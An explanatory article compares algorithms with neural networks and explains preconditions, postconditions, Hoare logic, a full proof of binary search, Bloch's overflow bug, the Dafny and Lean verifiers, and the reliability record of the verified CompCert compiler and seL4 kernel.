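# Algorithms compared with learned models: pseudocode, preconditions, postconditions and proof

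## Algorithms, learned models and the claim made for algorithms

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns any permitted input into an output. Long division is an algorithm, and so is the procedure a navigation app uses to find the shortest route between two towns. People devise the steps and often write them first in pseudocode, a notation for human readers that is laid out like a programming language but omits details only a machine needs. A neural network also turns inputs into outputs, but nobody writes its steps. It is a long calculation containing thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights using examples until the outputs are mostly right.

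People can prove that many algorithms give the right answer on every permitted input, but neural networks rarely come with such a proof. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Veličković and Blundell (2021) traced the advantage of algorithms to the strict conditions on their inputs. They wanted networks to gain some of the same strengths by imitating algorithms.

### Two ways to sort a list

Insertion sort is one of the simplest sorting algorithms. It moves through a list from left to right and keeps everything it has already passed in order. In pseudocode:

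```
for each position j, from the second to the last:
    k ← j
    while k is not the first position
          and the item just before k is larger than the item at k:
        swap those two items
        k ← k − 1
```

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) uses insertion sort on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1. The 2 moves past the 5, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3, 1. The 4 moves past the 5 and stops at the 2. Then the 3 moves past two numbers, the 1 moves past four, and the list reads 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The same few lines of pseudocode sort a list of any length. Sorting n items takes at most n(n−1)/2 comparisons. That limit is ten for five items, all of which this list needs, and 2,016 for sixty-four.

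Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small networks to do the same job. The networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models, but had only two layers. Each input was a list of 16 different whole numbers, which the network had to output one at a time, smallest first. Training ran for 60,000 rounds, each with 4,096 new random lists. After every round, an optimiser adjusted the weights slightly to make the correct next number more probable. The networks reached 100% accuracy early in training.

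Training such a network produces a table of decimal numbers, in which no line corresponds to "swap those two items". The researchers had to run further experiments, such as switching off one layer at a time, to find out roughly how the network sorted.

### Contracts, and what happens on new inputs

A precondition is what must be true of the input before a piece of code runs. A postcondition is what the code guarantees about the output if the precondition held. Together they form a contract, which is a common way to write a specification, the full statement of what a program should do. Veličković and Blundell give the example of sorting. The precondition is that the input is a finite list of integers in memory that the program may modify, and the postcondition is that the same memory then holds the same integers in ascending order.

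The sorting contract covers lists of any length, with values in any pattern. The evidence for a network, by contrast, consists of results on particular examples. Researchers call it generalisation when a model also succeeds on inputs that were not in its training data. If the new inputs differ in kind from the training data, researchers call them "out-of-distribution" and call the change distribution shift. Networks usually do worse on such inputs, as Numeroso (2024) notes in *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks*, whereas an algorithm works on any input that meets its precondition.

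The small sorting networks show how easily such a shift can occur unnoticed. When 16 numbers come from the range 1 to 256, neighbours in the sorted order are about 15 apart on average. With 128 numbers from the same range, the average gap is about 2, and with all 256, every gap is exactly 1. Longer lists therefore have smaller gaps, and lists with such small gaps hardly ever appeared in training. Some of the networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained sorted longer lists almost perfectly. Others failed on them and on scrambled runs of consecutive numbers, even short ones. Both kinds were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. In one batch of 100 networks, 74 failed in this way.

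More random testing at length 16 would have been very unlikely to expose the problem, because only 241 of the roughly 10²⁵ ways to pick 16 different numbers from 256 are consecutive runs. When the input had one wide gap between neighbouring values, every network, including the better ones, predicted the next number correctly up to some gap width and failed abruptly beyond it.

The failure on long lists was specific to the design used in the main experiment, where each layer had a single attention head, the component that weighs the other numbers in the sequence when the network picks the next one. With two heads per layer, the networks sorted long lists at every size the researchers tried. The experiment therefore does little to show that networks cannot sort, but it is good evidence that a network with a perfect test score at one list length can behave very differently at another.

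Earlier networks did much worse. In 2022 Veličković and colleagues trained five types of network on inputs of 16 items and tested them on inputs of 64. Average scores on the sorting tasks ranged from about 12% to 72%. The type that scored lowest on sorting had scored highest on most tasks when tested on inputs of 16.

Language models can also break the contract by changing the items they are asked to sort. Herbold (2025), in *SortBench*, asked seven models to sort lists of 2 to 256 items and scored separately whether the output was in order and whether it still held the original items. On the basic tasks, Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, scored 0.989 for order and 0.709 for keeping the items. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the seven, scored 0.997 and 0.970. On long lists, all the models dropped some items and added new ones, so checking only the order would have missed most of the errors.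 These figures describe models from early 2025 or before. A language model can avoid sorting the list itself by writing and running a sorting program, as McLeish (2024) observed of ChatGPT in *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning*, and any guarantee then applies to the program.

### Reliable, proved and understandable

People often praise algorithms as reliable, proved correct and understandable, but a system can have some of these properties without the others. A system is reliable if it seldom fails in use, which is measured by counting failures under stated conditions. It is proved correct if a mathematical argument shows that every input meeting the precondition leads to an output meeting the postcondition. It is understandable, or interpretable, if a person can follow how it reaches its output.

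Changing "larger" to "smaller" in the pseudocode above makes the program sort the list in descending order. The text is as readable as before, but the program is now wrong on almost every input. Readability helps a person find such a mistake, but readable pseudocode can still contain one.

Successful networks usually have a good record but no proof, and the record may reveal little about the mechanism. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) examined a standard network trained on the intermediate steps of insertion sort as well as the final answers. They decoded its internal state after each step on 64 lists of 16 items. By step 4 the state already yielded a fully sorted list in 32 cases, although insertion sort finishes none of those lists before step 14. The network was evidently not following the steps in its training data, but the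 test does not show what it did instead.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that must pass through a small set of named states after every step, such as "left element in the current comparison". Trained on lists of 16 items, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 items. A person can inspect its steps, but there is no proof that it always sorts correctly, and its design contains a good deal of human knowledge about insertion sort. The researchers also supplied the result of each comparison directly. When they removed an extra training signal that marked the end of each insertion, the network could not sort any list, even at length 16.

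A program can also be proved correct and still be unreliable. The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so the program can regularly fail users if the specification omits something they need or if real inputs violate the precondition. A proved program can also be hard to read, because its logic may be sound but too long for anyone to hold in mind.

### The claim of 2021

Veličković and Blundell argue that algorithms work in an abstract space, where inputs satisfy stringent preconditions, and that this has four benefits. Correctness becomes far easier to guarantee. Performance, meaning how time and memory use grow with input size, also becomes easier to guarantee. People can write "elegant and interpretable pseudocode". They can also see connections between problems that otherwise look unrelated, which Veličković and Blundell consider perhaps the most important benefit.

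A strict precondition can make a program faster and simpler, as searching a list shows. If the items may be in any order, a program looking for one number may have to examine all of them. If the precondition is that the list is sorted, the program can look at the middle item, discard the half that cannot contain the number, and repeat. It then needs to examine at most 20 items in a list of a million. The pseudocode is short because it does not have to handle unsorted lists. The argument for correctness is also short, because sorting guarantees that the number, if present, is always in the half that remains. However, if the list is unsorted, the program may report that a number is missing when it is there, and give no warning of the error.

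Veličković and Blundell acknowledge that limitation and illustrate it with railways. In a 1955 technical report for the RAND Corporation, T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross looked for the bottlenecks of a rail network. They treated junctions as points and tracks as lines between them, and gave each line a single number for its capacity. This problem turned out to be closely related to finding the greatest flow a network can carry, and decades of work on efficient algorithms followed. But someone had to estimate the capacities, which Harris and Ross called "to a considerable extent, an art". An algorithm given bad estimates finds an exact solution for a network that differs from the real one. *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, Veličković's 2023 article in The Gradient, repeats the point that a proof of correctness doesn't help when the algorithm runs on the wrong inputs.

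Veličković (2020) had already compared the two approaches in an April talk, *Graph Representation Learning for Algorithmic Reasoning*. The table arranges his points by subject, and a dash means his list has no entry there.

| | Algorithms | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Must match a specification | Can be raw and noisy |
| Larger or unfamiliar inputs | Work at any size | Unreliable beyond the training range |
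| A changed task | Not robust to variations | Models reusable across tasks |
| Correctness | Guaranteed | – |
| Inner workings | Interpretable operations | Hard to interpret |
| Combination | Built from reusable subroutines | – |
| Data needed to build | – | Very large amounts |

According to the article in The Gradient, people can rarely guarantee a neural network's accuracy, and errors accumulate when one network takes another's output as its input.

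The table's word "guaranteed" is too strong for algorithms as a class, because plenty of published and running code has no proof behind it and some of it is wrong. Veličković and colleagues were more careful in 2022, when they wrote that algorithms "can be verified or proven to be correct". The row on changed tasks also needs qualifying. Veličković and Blundell stress that algorithms apply widely, since an undergraduate textbook covers fewer than 60 and a subset of those can last a software engineer a whole career. But an algorithm that suits one problem may not suit a changed version of it. If a delivery firm no longer wants the shortest route but one that its drivers can follow safely, a person has to restate the problem and perhaps choose another algorithm. A network can often adapt through further training on new examples, if those examples exist.

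Algorithms and learned models differ less in performance than in correctness. A network of fixed size does a predictable amount of arithmetic for each output, so its running time is usually easy to estimate, but its users lack assurance that the answer is correct.

The 2021 paper asserts that guarantees are easier to obtain under strict preconditions but does not explain how to obtain them. A precondition and a postcondition guarantee nothing until someone has shown that the steps lead from one to the other. Interpretability also depends on the reader, so one has to measure how well programmers follow pseudocode and formal specifications in practice. The hardest question is how much of the contract still holds in a mixed system. Engineers add a learned part because the raw data do not meet any algorithm's precondition, or because they want a model to write the program for them.

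## How preconditions and postconditions support a proof of correctness

One can prove that a program meets its contract by writing a statement at each important point in the program and showing that if one statement is true, the next will be true when the program reaches it. Alan Turing proposed this method in a 1949 talk. Apt and Olderog (2019) recount in *Fifty years of Hoare's logic* that he asked programmers for "definite assertions" that a checker could confirm one by one, and that he tried the idea on a program that computes factorials.

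Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made the method exact for programs drawn as flowcharts. He attached a proposition to every arrow and required a proof for every box that if the proposition on the incoming arrow is true, the one on the outgoing arrow will be true too. If every box has such a proof, the proposition at the end of the flowchart is true whenever the program gets there, however many boxes it went through. Two years later, Tony Hoare did the same for ordinary program text in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, and a slightly altered form of his notation is now standard.

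### The Hoare triple and its rules

A Hoare triple has the form {P} C {Q}, where C is a piece of a program, P is its precondition and Q is its postcondition. It means that if P is true when C starts, Q will be true when C finishes. Five rules are enough to prove triples about simple programs. Hoare gave four of them in 1969, and the rule for conditionals followed in 1971. In the table, B is a test such as "x < 0", and all numbers are integers.

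| Rule | What one has to show | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Nothing | {Q with e in place of x} x ← e {Q} | {x + 1 > 10} x ← x + 1 {x > 10} |
| Sequence | {P} C {R} and {R} D {Q} | {P} C; D {Q} | {x > 9} x ← x + 1; x ← 2x {x > 20} |
| Conditional | {P and B} C {Q} and {P and not B} D {Q} | {P} if B then C else D {Q} | {true} if x < 0 then y ← −x else y ← x {y ≥ 0} |
| Loop | {P and B} C {P} | {P} while B do C {P and not B} | {x ≥ 0} while x > 0 do x ← x − 1 {x = 0} |
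| Consequence | P implies P′, {P′} C {Q′}, and Q′ implies Q | {P} C {Q} | {x = 50} x ← x + 1 {x > 0} |

The assignment rule works backwards, deriving the precondition by replacing x in the postcondition with the expression on the right of the arrow. For example, if x must be greater than 10 after x ← x + 1, the precondition is x + 1 > 10, because the new value of x is the old value plus 1. In the sequence example, the statement R is x > 10, which is the postcondition of the first assignment and the precondition of the second. The consequence rule covers cases in which the precondition is stronger than necessary or the postcondition is weaker than it could be.

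The loop rule needs a loop invariant, a statement P that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. If each pass preserves P, then P is true after any number of passes, by mathematical induction. When the loop stops, P is true and the loop's test is false. In the table's example, the invariant is x ≥ 0 and the failed test is x > 0, so x must be 0.

Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

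```
r ← x
q ← 0
while y ≤ r:
    r ← r − y
    q ← q + 1
```

The invariant is x = r + y·q. It is true at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so r + y·q stays the same. For 17 divided by 5, r runs through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q runs through 0, 1, 2 and 3, and r + 5q is 17 every time. The loop stops when r is smaller than y, and q is then the quotient and r the remainder.

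Hoare proved this for all non-negative x and y, including y = 0, for which the loop subtracts 0 from r for ever. The triple is still true because it only concerns runs that finish. Hoare himself pointed out that the proof doesn't show that the program finishes, and computer scientists now distinguish partial from total correctness. Partial correctness means that if the precondition is true at the start and the program finishes, the postcondition is true. Total correctness means that the program also finishes whenever the precondition is true at the start.

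To prove total correctness, one looks for a variant, a quantity, described by Floyd, that decreases at every step but cannot decrease forever. For the division program, Apt and Olderog add y > 0 to the precondition and use r as the variant. Each pass then reduces r by at least 1, and r never falls below 0, so the loop must stop.

### Computing backwards from the desired result

In 1975 Edsger Dijkstra extended the backward reading of the assignment rule to a method of calculating with whole programs. The weakest precondition of a program C for a postcondition Q is the least demanding condition under which C is certain to finish with Q true. Any other precondition that guarantees this implies the weakest one. To check a contract, one calculates the weakest precondition from the code and the postcondition, then checks whether the stated precondition implies it, which is a question about a formula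 rather than a program.

If a program runs x ← x + 1 and then x ← 2x, and the desired result is x > 20, the weakest precondition is found by working backwards from the last assignment. Replacing x by 2x in x > 20 gives 2x > 20, or x > 10. Replacing x by x + 1 in that gives x + 1 > 10, or x > 9. This condition is exact, since a starting value of 10 produces 22 while 9 produces only 20. For a conditional, the weakest precondition requires that the first branch's weakest precondition hold if the test is true, and the second branch's if it is false.

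The same calculation, every step of which a machine can do, shows whether a loop's body preserves an invariant. In the division program, the invariant x = r + y·q must be true at the end of a pass. Working backward through q ← q + 1 turns it into x = r + y·(q + 1), and working backward through r ← r − y turns that into x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1). This simplifies to x = r + y·q, the invariant the pass started with.

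Whole loops are harder, because the number of passes usually depends on the input and no general recipe gives a usable formula that covers all of them. In practice the programmer supplies the invariant. The proof must then show that the commands before the loop make the invariant true, that the body preserves it, and that the invariant and the failed loop test together imply the postcondition. A proof of total correctness must also check the variant.

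### Binary search, proved in full

Binary search, the halving method for sorted lists from the previous section, is short, but programmers have often got it wrong. The first version was published in 1946, and according to Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*, the first that worked for lists of every size appeared in 1962.

Meyer's *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* presents several plausible programs for searching a list, each of which fails on some input. One runs forever when it looks for 1 in the list 0, 0. Another reports that 0 is absent from a list whose only item is 0. A third, looking for 1 in the list 0, 0, tries to read a third item that does not exist. Running the programs on these inputs exposes the mistakes, but no practical number of tests can show that none are left. Meyer notes that even a program that multiplies two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs.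 Trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years.

The version below follows the last of Meyer's programs, except that it returns a position as soon as it finds the value and calculates the middle in the traditional way. The list t has n items in positions 1 to n, and "div" is division rounded down.

```
i ← 1
j ← n + 1
while i < j:
    m ← (i + j) div 2
    if t[m] < x:
        i ← m + 1
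    else if t[m] > x:
        j ← m
    else:
        return m
return 0
```

The precondition is that the list t is in ascending order. The postcondition is that the program returns a position from 1 to n where x appears, or 0 if x is not in the list.

The idea of the program is that if x occurs at all, it occurs between the two bounds, from position i up to but not including position j. Written out as an invariant, this has three parts:

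- 1 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ n + 1.
- Every item before position i is smaller than x.
- Every item from position j onwards is larger than x.

At the start, i is 1 and j is n + 1. There are no items before position 1 or from position n + 1 onwards, so the second and third parts are vacuously true. This also holds for an empty list, where n is 0 and both bounds are 1.

Now suppose the invariant is true and the loop makes another pass, so that i < j. The sum i + j is at least 2i and less than 2j. Halving it and rounding down gives a number m with i ≤ m < j. Position m therefore exists in the list, so the program can read it.

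If t[m] is smaller than x, then so is every item before it, because the list is in ascending order. Setting i to m + 1 keeps the second part of the invariant true. Since m < j, the new i is still no greater than j.

If t[m] is larger than x, then so is every item after it, because t is sorted. Setting j to m therefore keeps the third part true, and i ≤ j still holds because i ≤ m.

If t[m] is neither, it equals x, and m is a correct answer.

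If the loop ends without finding x, then i < j is false and i ≤ j is true, so i and j are equal. Every position in the list is then either before i or from j onwards, so each item is either smaller or larger than x. This means x is not in the list, and 0 is the right answer.

The variant is j − i. It is never negative, and each pass that does not return makes it smaller, since either i rises by at least 1 or j falls to m, which is less than j. So the program always finishes. The variant also limits the running time, because every pass at least halves it. Starting from a million, it reaches 0 within twenty passes, which is why the program examines at most 20 items in a million-item list.

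In a search for 9 in the list 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, the bounds i and j start at 1 and 8. The program compares 9 with 8 and moves i to 5. It then compares 9 with 21 and moves j to 6. Finally, it compares 9 with 13 and moves j to 5, where the bounds meet. The four items before position 5 are all smaller than 9 and the three from position 5 onwards are all larger, so the program returns 0.

The proof also shows what went wrong in the failed attempts. In the attempt that ran for ever, a pass could set i to m when m equalled i, so the search range did not shrink. The attempt that missed the only item in its list stopped with one position unexamined, so its invariant and failed loop test did not together imply the postcondition. In the third, i could jump past j. Each mistake breaks a different step of the proof, and anyone writing it out would have got stuck at that step.

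The proof uses the precondition, that the list is in order, only in the two cases where the program discards part of the list. The other steps hold even for an unordered list. The program would still finish and never read outside the list, and any position it returned would be correct, but an answer of 0 would no longer show that the value is absent.

### The bug that the proof missed

Bentley proved a binary search correct in *Programming Pearls* and also tested it. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it still contained a bug, and that his own version in Java's standard library had the same bug. The bug had been in the library for about nine years when it broke someone's program.

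The fault is in the line that calculates the middle. An ordinary Java integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Suppose the program above uses these integers to search a list of 1.5 billion items for a value in the upper half. After the first pass, i is 750,000,002 and j is 1,500,000,001. Both are within the limit, but their sum is 2,250,000,003, which the machine stores as −2,044,967,293. Half of that is still negative, so it is not a valid position in the list. Java stops the program with an error, while in C the consequences are unpredictable.

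The fix is to write m ← i + (j − i) div 2, which is mathematically equal to the original expression but no longer produces an intermediate result larger than j.

The proof fails at the claim that i ≤ m < j. This claim follows from the laws of arithmetic for ideal integers, which have no maximum, but the program ran on integers that have one. The proof was therefore valid for a slightly different program. For the original code to be correct on 32-bit integers, the contract needs another precondition, which nobody had written down. Because i + j can reach 2n + 1, n must be less than 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The repaired code requires only that n + 1 fit in a 32-bit integer.

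*A survey of binary search* mentions a long discussion about whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type. Both sides describe the same mismatch between the integers for which the algorithm is correct and the integers the machine supplies. The contract did not specify which kind the algorithm needed.

Hoare had seen the problem of overflow in 1969, when he listed three things a computer might do with a result that is too large: never complete the operation, substitute the largest number it can represent, or wrap round. His basic axioms for non-negative integers are true under all three. Hoare (2009) explained in *Retrospective* that he wanted axioms weak enough to suit the very different machines of the time. But if a proof depends on a particular treatment of overflow, he wrote, the programmer has to state that treatment as a precondition. Bentley too had warned that his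 proof did not rule out run-time errors, including word overflow.

Bloch concluded that a program has to be tested as well as proved correct. This is sensible advice, but this bug is a weak argument for it. Testing missed the bug for as long as the proof did, because it appears only with a list of about a billion items, a size Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s. A proof that used the machine's actual arithmetic would have exposed it without running the program. A second example in Bloch's article is his first fix for C, which added the two numbers, let them overflow and then reinterpreted the result. A reader pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, and Bloch corrected the line in 2008.

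### What a contract has to include

A complete proof can also be worthless if the postcondition is too weak. If the contract of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, it is easy to prove correct a program that always returns an empty list, or one that replaces every item with 0. The contract must also require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with every item present as many times as before. When Hoare and M. Foley proved Hoare's sorting program Quicksort correct in 1971, they used both conditions and also required that the program leave everything outside the section being sorted unchanged. The language models in Herbold's tests failed mostly on the rearrangement condition.

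For the insertion sort of the previous section, the second condition is easy to prove, because the program changes the list only by swapping neighbouring items, which never adds or removes anything. Proving that the list is in order takes two invariants. Before each round of the outer loop, all items before position j are in order. During the round, the items up to position j are in order except for the one being moved, which is smaller than every item it has passed. When that item stops, it has either reached the first position or met an item that is no larger, so all the items up to position j are in order.

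The binary search contract has the same kind of gap. It requires t[m] = x at the end, and a program could achieve that by writing x into position 1 and returning 1. The contract must also require that the list does not change. Hoare knew that his division contract had this kind of gap too, and called it a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. A program that set x, r and q to 0 and y to 1 would also meet it.

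These omissions matter most when one program uses another. A programmer who calls a sorting routine does not need to read its code. Its contract serves as a lemma in the proof of the larger program, as Hoare put it, and the structure of the proof mirrors the structure of the program. For example, if a program sorts a list and then searches it for x, the sequence rule joins the two parts because the postcondition of the sort includes the precondition of the search. But proving that the search shows whether x was in the original list also requires the condition that the sorted list is a rearrangement of the original. If the postcondition required only ascending order, the sort could drop x, and the search would correctly report that x is absent from the remaining list.

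Hoare pointed out that a routine can therefore be replaced by any other that meets the same contract, and every proof that relied on the old one remains valid. A team can swap insertion sort for Quicksort without checking the programs that call it. Those programs will still give correct answers, although their speed may change because an ordinary contract does not cover running time.

### How software finds and checks proofs

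Even Hoare found his formal proofs "excessively tedious". His proof of a division program takes twelve lines, which is longer than the program. Floyd suggested in 1967 that programmers might write down only the conditions at the entrances and one statement for each innermost loop, and leave the rest to a machine. Modern verifiers work in a similar way.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that began at Microsoft Research. The programmer writes the contract and the invariants next to the code. For binary search they look like this, with positions counted from 0 and −1 standing for "absent":

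```
method Search(t: array<int>, x: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall a, b :: 0 <= a < b < t.Length ==> t[a] <= t[b]
  ensures r == -1 || (0 <= r < t.Length && t[r] == x)
  ensures r == -1 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < t.Length ==> t[k] != x

  while i < j
    invariant 0 <= i <= j <= t.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> t[k] < x
    invariant forall k :: j <= k < t.Length ==> t[k] > x
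```

The line marked "requires" is the precondition, and the lines marked "ensures" are the postcondition. The symbol ==> means "implies". Dafny rejects any method that changes an existing array without declaring the change, which closes the loophole described above.

To verify a program, Dafny translates the code and its contract into a simpler language called Boogie, without running the program. The Boogie tool then produces logical formulas by a calculation like Dijkstra's. Frade and Pinto (2008), in *Verification Conditions for Source-level Imperative Programs*, derive such a generator from Hoare's rules and stress that it depends on the programmer's annotations. One of the formulas for binary search amounts to the claim that if the array is sorted, the invariant is true, i < j, m is the middle and t[m] < x, then every item up to and including position m is smaller than x.

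Boogie passes each formula to an automatic solver, normally Z3. The solver looks for values that make all the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If it can show that none exist, it has proved the formula. If it finds some, Dafny reports which line of the contract may fail. The solver may also stop without an answer or run out of time. A failed verification can therefore mean that the program is wrong, that an invariant is missing or too weak, or that the solver could not find a proof that exists. Meyer describes AutoProof, a verifier for Eiffel that also uses Boogie and Z3 and automatically proves the repaired binary search correct.

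When one method calls another, Dafny uses only the called method's contract. It checks that the precondition is true at the point of the call and then assumes the postcondition. Each method therefore needs only one proof, however many others call it.

Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit in either proofs or compiled programs, so the traditional midpoint calculation, (i + j) / 2, is correct with them. A programmer who wants the speed of 32-bit integers declares a type with that range. Dafny then requires a proof that i + j stays within the range, and reports Bloch's overflow bug as a verification error.

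Dafny might accept a wrong program if the translation, Boogie or Z3 contains a mistake. These components belong to the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for a proof to show what it appears to show. The trusted base also includes the specification, as well as the compiler and the hardware unless someone has proved those correct.

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that also started at Microsoft Research, keeps the proof-checking part of the trusted base small. A Lean proof is an object that can be stored and inspected, written in the same language as the programs. For example, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. Every statement corresponds to a type, roughly as "integer" is a type, and a proof is correct if it has the type that corresponds to its statement. Lean can therefore check a proof by checking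 its type, which only requires applying a fixed set of rules.

The part of Lean that does this checking is the kernel. Users rarely write out full proofs for it. They call programs known as tactics, which search for a proof and construct the object. The step in binary search that shows the middle to lie between the bounds takes one line:

```
example (i j : Nat) (h : i < j) : i ≤ (i + j) / 2 ∧ (i + j) / 2 < j := by omega
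```

Here "omega" is a tactic for arithmetic with whole numbers, and ∧ means "and". The tactic can be as complicated as its programmers like, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. A faulty tactic can fail to find a proof or construct a bad one, which the kernel rejects. Only a fault in the kernel could let a false statement through, and the kernel is small enough that other people can examine it or write a second checker to compare. Users still have to check for unproved assumptions, which Lean permits but can list on request, and read the statement being proved carefully. The line above is true because it is about numbers without an upper limit, but it is as misleading a guide to 32-bit Java as Bentley's proof was.

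A proof in Lean usually takes more work than one in Dafny, because the user often has to lay out the main steps rather than hope that the solver will find the argument.

### Testing contracts while the program runs

Preconditions and postconditions are useful even without a proof. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer developed design by contract and built it into the Eiffel programming language. Programmers write preconditions and postconditions as part of each routine, and the running program can check them. If the precondition is false, the caller is at fault, and if the precondition was true but the postcondition is false, the routine is at fault. Either way, the program stops at or near the mistake and indicates which is at fault, rather than producing a strange result thousands of steps later.

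Such a check covers only the runs that take place. If integers can overflow, a check that m lies between i and j would catch Bloch's bug the first time it occurred, but the bug would never occur in tests with short lists.

Checks also take time, sometimes more than the algorithm they check. Confirming that a million items are in order takes 999,999 comparisons, while the binary search itself examines at most 20 items. If the search finds x, one comparison confirms the answer, but confirming directly that x is absent requires reading the whole list. Developers therefore often run the slow checks during testing and switch them off in the finished product. A proof needs no checks at run time, and Eiffel programmers can start by testing their contracts and later use the same contracts in AutoProof.

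### Where the method runs out

Most of the human effort in a proof like the one above goes into finding the invariant. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, write that finding sound and useful ones "remains a challenge". An invariant has to be weak enough to be true at the start, strong enough to yield the postcondition when the loop ends, and preserved by each pass. In binary search, for example, 1 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ n + 1 is always true, but on its own it does not help to show that x is absent.

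There is no recipe for finding an invariant, but some habits help. Furia and colleagues found that many invariants follow common patterns. Meyer observes that an invariant is always a generalisation of the goal. For example, binary search ends when the stretch that could still contain x is empty, and the invariant describes the same situation with a stretch of any length. Meyer also advises programmers to write the loop and the invariant together, which is much easier than finding an invariant for code that someone else has already finished.

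Some features of real programming languages make proofs harder. The assignment rule is valid only if changing x changes nothing else. Suppose y is 3 and is another name for the same place in memory as x. Then x ← 4 changes y to 4 as well, and a proof that y is still 3 would be wrong. Hoare listed pointers, which create such double names, among the features that "present real difficulty". Researchers have since extended his rules to pointers, recursion, objects and programs that run in parallel, but the contracts are longer and the proofs more complicated.

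No tool, however good, can decide for every triple whether it is true. If a program C needs no input, the triple {true} C {false} is true in the sense of partial correctness exactly when C never finishes, because no final state can satisfy "false". A method that could decide every triple could therefore decide for every such program whether it finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

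Apt and Olderog explain why no sound proof system can prove every true triple. The consequence rule relies on facts about numbers, and no system of axioms and rules can prove all the true statements of arithmetic and no false ones. This limit comes from arithmetic rather than from Hoare's rules. Stephen Cook showed in 1978 that the rules suffice to prove every true partial-correctness triple about programs with simple loops, provided that one may assume every true statement about the data and that the assertion language can express the necessary invariants.

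These results concern all possible programs, and programmers seldom set out to write ones that are hard to verify. Floyd expected that most correct programs could be proved to finish. But the results mean that a verifier that never accepts a wrong program must sometimes fail on a correct one. The programmer then has to add an invariant, prove an intermediate fact or rewrite the code until the verifier can prove it correct.

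## How reliable proved programs have been in use

A proof covers only what the specification states, so the only way to learn how often proved programs fail is to test them or watch them in use. The best comparison with unproved programs comes from compilers. A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions a processor can run, and a bug in the compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one without warning.

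### Random tests of C compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of testing 11 compilers with random programs. The generator, Csmith, writes C programs that have only one correct result. This is difficult because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of operation undefined, such as signed integer overflow, and lets the compiler choose among several behaviours in 52 other cases.

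The test compiles each random program with several compilers and runs each compiled version, which prints a number summarising the final values of the program's variables. If one version prints a different number from the rest, its compiler is probably at fault, so the testers don't need to know the right answer in advance. The method would miss an error that all the compilers shared, but the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

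Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, meaning they had to be fixed before the next release. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

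One of the 11 was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France developed with a machine-checked proof. The proof shows, roughly, that the compiled program does only what the C program allows. Csmith still found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. In one, the compiled program compared −1 with another number as if no number could be negative. The proof did not cover the front end, which reads the C text and prepares it for translation, and all six bugs were there. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the code responsible.

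Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert put −44,432 in a 16-bit instruction field that cannot hold a number below −32,768. The description omitted this limit, so the proof could not expose the mistake. The assembler, a separate program that handles CompCert's output, rejected the number.

Csmith found many bugs in the middle ends of the other compilers, which rewrite programs to make them faster. It found no such bugs in CompCert's middle end, which CompCert's proof covers. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler for which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time.

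This is good evidence that the proof made CompCert more reliable, because all the compilers faced the same kind of test. But CompCert also performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which leaves fewer places for bugs, and Csmith's programs did not include floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. Testing also made the ordinary compilers much more reliable. In an experiment with a million random programs, LLVM's rate of wrong translations fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8, after its developers had fixed dozens of bugs that Csmith had found. The improvement on other programs was probably smaller, because the programs in the experiment came from the same generator that had exposed the bugs.

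### The seL4 kernel

A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which has full control of the machine and keeps running programs separate. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that the C code of one microkernel, seL4, does only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes and finishes every request, whatever the other programs do. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops one program from reading or changing another's data without permission.

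The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. The later proof about reading data does not cover timing, so a program might still obtain secret data by measuring how long an operation takes.

The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 165,000, or 19 for every line of code. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. (Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives the time as twenty years, but the unit is person-years.) Proving the C code correct turned up 144 bugs that earlier testing had missed.

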